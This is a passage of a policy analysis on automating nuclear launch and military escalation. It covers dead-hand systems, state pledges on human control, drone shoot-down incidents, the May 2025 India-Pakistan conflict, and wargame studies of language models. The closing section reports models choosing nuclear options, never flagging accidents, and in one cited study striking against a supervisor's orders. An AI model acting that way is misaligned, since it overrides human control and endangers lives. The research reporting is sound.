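Such a threat can work even if the target only partly believes it. Suppose British ministers would abandon Estonia if the risk of a nuclear attack rose above 2 per cent, and they see a 1 per cent chance that a Russian president would deliberately start a nuclear war over it. Russia then announces an automatic launch system. Even if ministers think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the system exists and that nobody can switch it off, the total risk rises to about 6 per cent, three times what they would accept.

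The experiment captures only part of a real crisis. Its participants learned of the automation from the scenario, whereas Russia would have to convince NATO that it had given up control, and could hardly publish its software as proof. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so any sample of them is small and gives an imprecise estimate of the effect. Members of parliament answering a questionnaire also have no allies to consult and no intelligence officers to advise them that the machine is probably fake.

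The results are good evidence that a leader might be tempted to make such a threat, but weaker evidence that the threat would succeed. The leader would also risk the machine misidentifying an exercise as an intervention. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could not frighten an enemy into backing down. They seem to have wanted it as insurance instead.

### Why leaders might refuse

A June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, now or later. Politicians trust their own judgement and are unlikely to let software pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed automating the decision would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for the chairman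 of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping.

The essay also argues that there is little military need to automate the launch decision. Conventional forces want AI because they have to find and hit thousands of moving targets, often within minutes. Nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful but limited, because China would probably not advertise for help with its most secret systems.

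An enemy that could manipulate an automatic launch system's data might make it report a nonexistent attack, hide a real one, or fake the reply from headquarters that tells a dead hand to stand down. Even a government that wants guaranteed retaliation therefore has reason to distrust such a system, because an enemy who learned to deceive the system could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles.

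Horowitz similarly argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they test them before buying. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew because he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

These arguments are convincing when the leader is alive and able to decide, but they do much less to rule out a dead hand, because a leader gives up nothing by settling what should happen after his death. Soviet leaders guarded their authority as jealously as anyone and still built such a system, Perimeter.

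Autocrats may also trust machines more than they trust their officers. Horowitz suggests that a ruler who fears a coup, or fears that soldiers will refuse to fire, might like a system that needs fewer people between the ruler and the missiles. AI Frontiers starts from the same desire for control but reaches the opposite conclusion. Which is right probably depends on whether a particular ruler fears a software fault more than a disloyal general.

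### Who would be most tempted?

Horowitz predicts that states unsure of their second strike will take more risks with automation. These states have more to gain, since a government that is sure it can retaliate gets little from a faster or more automatic system and takes on a new risk of error. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept that risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly expect automated launch to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises.

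The United States fits the theory well. Its submarines give it a very secure second strike, and its senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system.

Russia fits the theory less well. It has more nuclear warheads than any other country and many ways to deliver them, yet it has shown the most interest in automation. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, later named Poseidon, and Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional military weakness, which may force it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is plausible, but it adds a second cause to the theory.

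The Soviet Union already had the world's largest arsenal when it built Perimeter. Its leaders had more reason to worry about their own survival than about their missiles, because from late 1983 the United States was placing accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. The theory works better if "second strike" includes the people who would order it, because a state with thousands of safe warheads can still fear that nobody will be left to use them.

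Schwartz and Horowitz cite a forecast that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, which should make its leaders more confident and reduce any wish to automate. But Su and colleagues say that fear of "false negatives", meaning failure to notice a stealthy and precise attack, pushes states towards more automation. One of them, Lora Saalman, wrote about this fear in China as early as 2018. China could give AI a large part in early warning while Xi or his successor keeps the decision to launch.

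Pakistan has much better reasons to feel vulnerable, with a small arsenal and a stronger neighbour whose missiles could arrive within minutes. But it is thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles, so software alone could not launch a nuclear strike. It also has no early-warning satellites to supply an automated system with data. In a crisis, giving field commanders more authority would be much easier than automating the decision.

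Attitudes to AI may matter as much as the balance of forces in a state's decision to automate. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first trust a new technology too much, then lose faith in it after accidents, and finally learn what it can and cannot do. Putting AI into nuclear systems is most dangerous in the first period, when enthusiasm can bring a system into service before people understand its faults. Too little trust is also risky, because officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

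Horowitz acknowledges that armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so there is hardly any evidence to test his theory. The little historical evidence that exists predates modern AI and partly supports the theory.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements of seven nuclear-armed states, and the differences in their wording are important.

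| Who and when | Key words |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" that are "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
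| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons "under human control" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |

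Pakistan has also said that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The American, British and French promise of 2022 is the broadest, because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes the warning and advice that come before it. France referred to the promise again in its 2026 report to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision itself, so either country could rely on AI for every warning and recommendation and still comply with the statement.

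The US Congress also chose narrower language. Under section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI must not weaken the American rule of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons. That wording requires human action to carry out the order, but it does not require anyone to check the information that led the president to give it.

In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Its 2026 promise that human judgement plays a "decisive role" might be compatible with Perimeter, depending on what the officers in that system can do.

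China changed its position on human control of nuclear weapons during 2024. In September it declined to join about 60 countries that endorsed it at a summit in Seoul, to which the organisers had not invited Russia, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later Xi and Biden endorsed it in Lima, after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House's statement on the agreement.

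Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, The Edge Singapore reported. AI Frontiers argues that the two presidents could agree so easily because neither would ever have considered it. That means the promise required no concession from either president, but it may still be useful if a later leader is tempted to break it.

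Donald Trump and Xi met several times in 2026. Before their May summit in Beijing, Chatham House urged them to reaffirm the 2024 statement in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization", but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

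Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is much less specific. It reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but mentions neither military nor nuclear decisions.

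Bessent's words would cover both conventional and nuclear attacks, whereas the 2024 statement covers only nuclear ones. But neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, watches a screen, or only switches the system on in advance.

The older promises have the same weakness. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it should cover. The Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce human control. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their ability to launch a second strike to be the least willing to sign a binding agreement, because they have the most to gain from an automatic response. North Korea, which already has a law on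 automatic retaliation, is not on the association's list of seven states.

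## Do clashes between unmanned systems raise or lower tension?

Governments have usually responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Some researchers therefore expect unmanned systems to make crises safer. Others expect them to make crises more dangerous, because states may attack unmanned systems more readily and because machines may one day also choose how to respond.

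### What officers do when they lose a drone

The best evidence for a calming effect comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air headquarters and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shoot-down.

All the teams faced the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an American ally, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned they had lost a Predator drone. The other three learned they had lost an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and its crew of four.

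None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher alert level or a show of force. One army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

Lin-Greenberg's explanation is partly that a lost drone costs little, so teams that lost one saw less need to destroy Katunia's air defences before those defences could do more harm. Emotions also differed. The drone teams made jokes, with one player asking where to bury the survivors. Two of the teams that had lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

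Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the same three teams would have struck regardless of the type of aircraft, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three only one time in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was captured or rescued. Officers thus seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

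Most of the drone teams still worried about looking weak. One team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. The fighters would have had pilots, so people could have died in the next incident.

The players responded to a script rather than an opposing team, and all had American military backgrounds. Elected leaders might care more about public anger than they did. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones.

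### Shoot-downs between real rivals

The closest real comparison is between two Turkish shootdowns of Russian aircraft in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both incidents involved the same countries and the same border, although the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost there in a few weeks.

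On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The World (2022) argues that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war. President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

But the United States came close to a much stronger response. Trump had approved strikes on Iranian targets and, by his own account, called them off ten minutes beforehand because they might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of casualties gave him a reason to stop, but it had not kept him from approving the attack. Iran may also have distinguished between machines and people, since an Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby.

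The next case involved the two largest nuclear powers. On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and neither country used force in response.

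In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot several down. Poland called for consultations with its allies, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east. Russia did not retaliate for the lost drones, and NATO did not attack their launch sites.

These examples concern drones that were destroyed, but a drone that kills people can provoke a much stronger response. Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times between October 2023 and January 2024, and the United States replied with a few limited strikes. Then a militia drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Within a week, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

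### Safer incidents, but more of them

If shooting down a drone carries little risk of retaliation, states may do it more often. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in a separate wargame. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) adds that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force in the first place, because using them seems low-risk.

More frequent incidents can cancel out the benefit of making each one safer. Suppose two rivals have one incident a year involving crewed aircraft, with a 10 per cent chance that it leads to strikes, and that the chance for a drone incident is only 2 per cent. With three drone incidents a year instead, the annual risk of strikes is about 6 per cent, which is lower than with crewed aircraft, but with ten it rises to about 18 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, as nobody has measured the real rates.

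In a later book, according to Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", the series of steps between peace and all-out war. Extra steps give a government more places to stop, but they also make the next step up look smaller.

### The RAND wargame

The best-known evidence of danger comes from a single wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems.

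The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published a move-by-move account. In it, China left many decisions to machines, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but had more people on its ships and submarines. Japan and the United States kept more decisions with people and sent more unmanned systems to the front.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, but China only watched.

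Next, a Chinese AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side did not understand its purpose, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations, used AI and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft.

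Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

Wong and her colleagues wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. She recalls that "it was a different game" after the submarine sank.

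RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. Judging by the moves, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand the AI's blockade, and China may have seen unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk targets. Japan and the United States sank the submarine because people had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and that decision took far longer than the split-second exchanges of a flash war.

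The players also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, because a government that puts its own people at risk shows more clearly that it is willing to fight.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game cannot show that automation caused the escalation. RAND did not run a matching game in which people made all the decisions, whereas Lin-Greenberg compared teams that differed only in the aircraft they had lost. A blockade of Japan and attacks on its shipping could easily lead to war without any AI.

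RAND's game nevertheless fits well with Lin-Greenberg's results, since people in both studies reacted far more strongly to deaths than to destroyed machines. RAND's game continued long enough to show how attacks on machines can lead to attacks on people.

Breaking Defense (2024) describes a later tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, which placed large unmanned fleets in a crisis in the South China Sea. The resulting report recommended that the United States lead on rules for avoiding collisions. Like RAND's game, this game is better evidence of which events experts consider plausible than of how likely those events are.

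### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones against each other in large numbers for the first time. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility, and attacked it on 7 May. The table is based on *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, with some details from other accounts.

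| Time | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Hit nine sites it linked to terrorism, using missiles, bombs, artillery and drones | Claimed to have shot down six Indian jets; evidence supports up to four |
| Night of 7–8 May | Reported drone and missile attacks on 15 places | Denied attacking |
| 8 May | Sent drones against air-defence radars and said it had disabled one in Lahore | Said it had brought down or jammed 29 drones |
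| Night of 8–9 May | Sent armed drones against four air-defence sites and said it had destroyed a radar | Sent drones and missiles to 36 places, by India's count; said it had shot down 48 more drones |
| Night of 9–10 May | Hit air bases and other military sites across Pakistan | Fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles |
| 10 May | Ceasefire | Ceasefire |

The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* gives the count of 36 places, and Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* reports the claim of 29 drones. Officials on both sides spoke of hundreds of drones in total. The figures are uncertain because both governments exaggerated or concealed a good deal.

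The drones did little physical damage. Clary found that Pakistan's drone and missile attacks had almost no visible effect on Indian military sites. The total death toll appears to be under 200. More than 50 of those people died in firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, mostly from older weapons such as mortars and artillery.

At least one type of drone in the conflict fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. India reportedly used the Israeli-made Harpy, which searches an area for radar signals after launch and dives into the source by itself. The newer Harop can send video to an operator, who picks the target. Pakistan's drones included the Turkish Songar, an armed drone flown by remote control, and many basic models probably used to clutter Indian radars and probe the defences.

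Although a Harpy can find a radar without help, people apparently decided when to launch each round of attacks. India responded to the drones sent on the night of 7 May the next morning, and its commanders had hours to choose the targets.

The two sides misread each other even with hours to think. Because Pakistan denied the first night's attack, many Pakistanis saw India's counterattack on 8 May as new aggression. India said it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity", but its targets included Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while the reported Pakistani attack had been on smaller places. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones encourage restraint because their loss is easy to hide, with no captured pilot to appear on television. Here the same deniability made it harder to tell who was replying to whom. *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*,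 by the Indian analyst Basrur (2025), similarly warns that drones allow deniable strikes but increase the risk of miscalculation.

### How the conflict ended

On 8 May, US Vice-President JD Vance said the war was "none of our business". The next day he called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi after the US government received what CNN called "alarming intelligence". Clary points out that the warning came before that night's heavy strikes and that its content is not public. The Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

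Clary credits the United States with a major part in arranging the ceasefire, although India says the two armed forces agreed to it directly. Both governments declared victory. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) examines the role of third parties in controlling escalation and the face-saving stories that helped end the fighting.

### Did the drones restrain the fighting?

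There is a good case that drones lowered tension between India and Pakistan. Clary found no evidence that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace, so no pilot could be captured or killed over enemy territory. Joshua White, in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which is common in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles, which might signal preparations for nuclear use. White writes that neither military treated the nightly drones as cause for extreme alarm.

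Analysts who are more worried point to what the drones attacked. India's drones targeted the radars that protected Pakistan from India's air force, so each successful strike made a larger air attack easier. An analyst quoted in the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* said the use of drones was restrained in one sense, but that this assessment would change entirely if they were a prelude to a broader air campaign. Two nights later, Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases. White warns that losing a critical radar could provoke disproportionate retaliation in a future crisis, particularly when false reports are circulating.

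The drones may have done little to prepare the way, though. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, they destroyed almost no air-defence systems relative to the number of drones launched. The paper predicts that the next conflict will open with long-range missiles that home in on radars. If so, the drones' poor performance could make the next war start at a higher level of violence.

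The sequence of events does not settle the argument. India's first attack already included cruise missiles, and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets before the drone exchanges began. Clary thinks that the conflict could have ended on 7 May, but that Pakistan's leaders apparently judged their success in the air too small to deter further attacks. Drones let them continue without risking pilots. Without drones, Pakistan's leaders might have stopped, or might have used missiles two days earlier.

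Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, report that India's government now believes it can fight a conventional war without provoking nuclear use. The government has also come to prefer "non-contact warfare", which uses missiles, drones and cyber operations but sends no ground troops across the border. A year after the conflict, Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, was still comparing India's and Pakistan's rival accounts of it and what these could mean for the next crisis. If both governments believe they controlled the escalation, each may take a larger risk next time.

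### When machines also choose the response

People chose the response in all these real cases. Lin-Greenberg's explanation for restraint depends on someone being able to see that nobody died and decide to do less. Software that automatically returns fire would treat a drone and a crewed aircraft alike unless its designers had programmed it to distinguish them. They could forbid any automatic response to the loss of a drone, but an enemy who discovered the rule could destroy drones without triggering one.

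According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND distinguishes between who makes the decisions and who is physically present on the battlefield. The table applies this distinction to the evidence.

| Who chooses the response | Mostly machines on the battlefield | Mostly people on the battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lower risk: the drone losses of 2019 and 2023 | Higher risk: the Russian jet in 2015 |
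| Machines | No real case; two swarms in a flash war would belong here | Highest risk in RAND's analysis; closest to China's side in the game |

If two swarms destroyed only each other, their governments might lose nothing but money. But disputed seas and borders are full of people. In the opening illustration of the two navies, the first attack hits a drone, but the first reply hits a destroyer with a crew of several hundred.

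Leaders can choose not to retaliate even after an attack kills someone. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. American officials had already planned to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but President John F. Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. A system programmed to carry out the original plan would have bombed the site at once, killing Soviet soldiers.

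India is trying to speed up its decisions. Lalwani and colleagues report that slow communications and manual data handling held back its commanders in 2025. They say India plans to use AI to combine information and to expand automated command systems such as AkashTeer, which is used for air defence. Faster decisions need not make escalation more likely if people still decide on each counterattack. The 2025 conflict lasted about 88 hours, long enough for Vance to change his mind and telephone Modi.

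## Do language models escalate more than people in simulated crises?

Language models sometimes choose more aggressive actions than human experts in the same simulated crisis, but the direct evidence is limited and comes from models that are now old. Researchers have tested newer models without human players, and the results vary widely with the rules. In one set of games, almost every match reached what the study counted as nuclear use, while in a large benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

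The question matters because armed forces already use language models to analyse intelligence and prepare options, as the United States did with Claude in the war with Iran. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the US military reportedly began testing five models for planning in a simulated conflict in 2023. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plan to connect the command systems of all its forces also covers nuclear command and control. Even if an officer signs every order, a model may have written the list of options. If the model favours force and the officer has two minutes to decide, automation bias could lead the officer to choose force too.

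The best-known early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run imaginary countries: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them, on rare occasions, turned to extreme violence or nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base once explained a full nuclear attack with the words "I just want to have peace in the world." A 2025 study of 12 newer models, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

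### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Most of the recent headlines come from *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

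On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models received only descriptions of the options in words, without numbers or a ranking.

| Type of option | Number | Examples |
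|---|---:|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Symbolic restraint, withdrawal, complete surrender |
| Return to positions before the crisis | 1 | |
| Pressure and war without nuclear weapons | 11 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals, threats and first use | 5 | Moving tactical weapons forward, one strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Several tactical strikes, a threat to destroy cities |
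| All-out nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

The widely quoted figure of 95 per cent refers to two separate findings. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Also in 20 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical use, which begins with a single strike on a military target. The exception, a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the signalling figure in its headline and quotes Payne on tactical use further down. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported only tactical use.

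The category of tactical use includes every option above the first strike on the ladder, and two of those options are threats to destroy cities. A game could therefore count as nuclear use before either side had fired a nuclear weapon.

The figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. AI Frontiers, although sceptical of the whole genre, wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". Payne lists 28 choices at the tactical level or above that came before the last turn of a game. The last turns can have added at most two per game, or 42 in all, so at most 70 of about 650 choices, or roughly one in ten, were at that level. That rate is enough to produce the headline figure because an average game contained 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once.

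All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario where an enemy strike appeared imminent. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through accidents that Payne had built in to imitate the confusion of war. Accidents could only escalate an action, and any nuclear-level choice had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had picked a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

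Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that suffered one knew it was an accident. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents that it was unintended, but none ever did, and the opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to work hard to avoid misreading accidents this way during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

No model made a concession in any of the roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any of them took was returning to its starting positions, which happened 45 times. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

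### Deadlines and the scoring

GPT-5.2 escalated more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one game in six, and it lost all four of the games it played against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. One scenario gave a whole mining concession to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and won by ordering a limited nuclear strike, for the stated reason that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

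Claude escalated about as far in games with a deadline as in open-ended ones, but against other models it won every open-ended game and only a third of those with a deadline. Based on GPT-5.2's earlier moves, Claude predicted that it would remain restrained, and was unprepared when it did not at the deadline.

The deadline may not explain all of the change, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that defeat meant the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the reverse effect in a simpler game. When models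 knew in advance which round would be the last, war came later, after 1.7 peaceful rounds on average, although it still came early in many games.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. Conceding could only lose territory under these rules, so the models' refusal to concede was partly good play, and a human who cared only about winning might have done the same.

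### One question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the opponent and the score. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. The others ask about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario the model advises a nuclear-armed state and must recommend one of five options:

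- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The researchers varied the country and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

A model that answered at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time. In the escalation scenarios, the rates ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude never recommended nuclear use. ERNIE and GLM both come from Chinese companies, so the developer's nationality does not explain the difference between them.

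The choice of country affected the models' answers more than the wording of the scenario did. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers on average when North Korea had the leading role, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter an invasion. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

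Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

The least reassuring result concerns repetition. The models often changed their answer when the researchers asked the same question again.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
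|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| **All models** | **43%** | **24%** |

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the tactical level in every deadline game at King's, yet recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a 2 per cent chance per choice would lead to nuclear use in almost half of games with 31 choices. But most of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since in the benchmark GPT-5.2 was not losing to anyone and nothing rewarded it for a stronger move.

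### Models and experts in the same game

Neither study had human players, so neither can show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The game deals with autonomous weapons more directly than most. An American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first advise the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president uses it regardless of their advice, and it misfires and kills Chinese militia members. The teams then recommend what to do next. They can choose among 21 actions over the two rounds, none of them nuclear.

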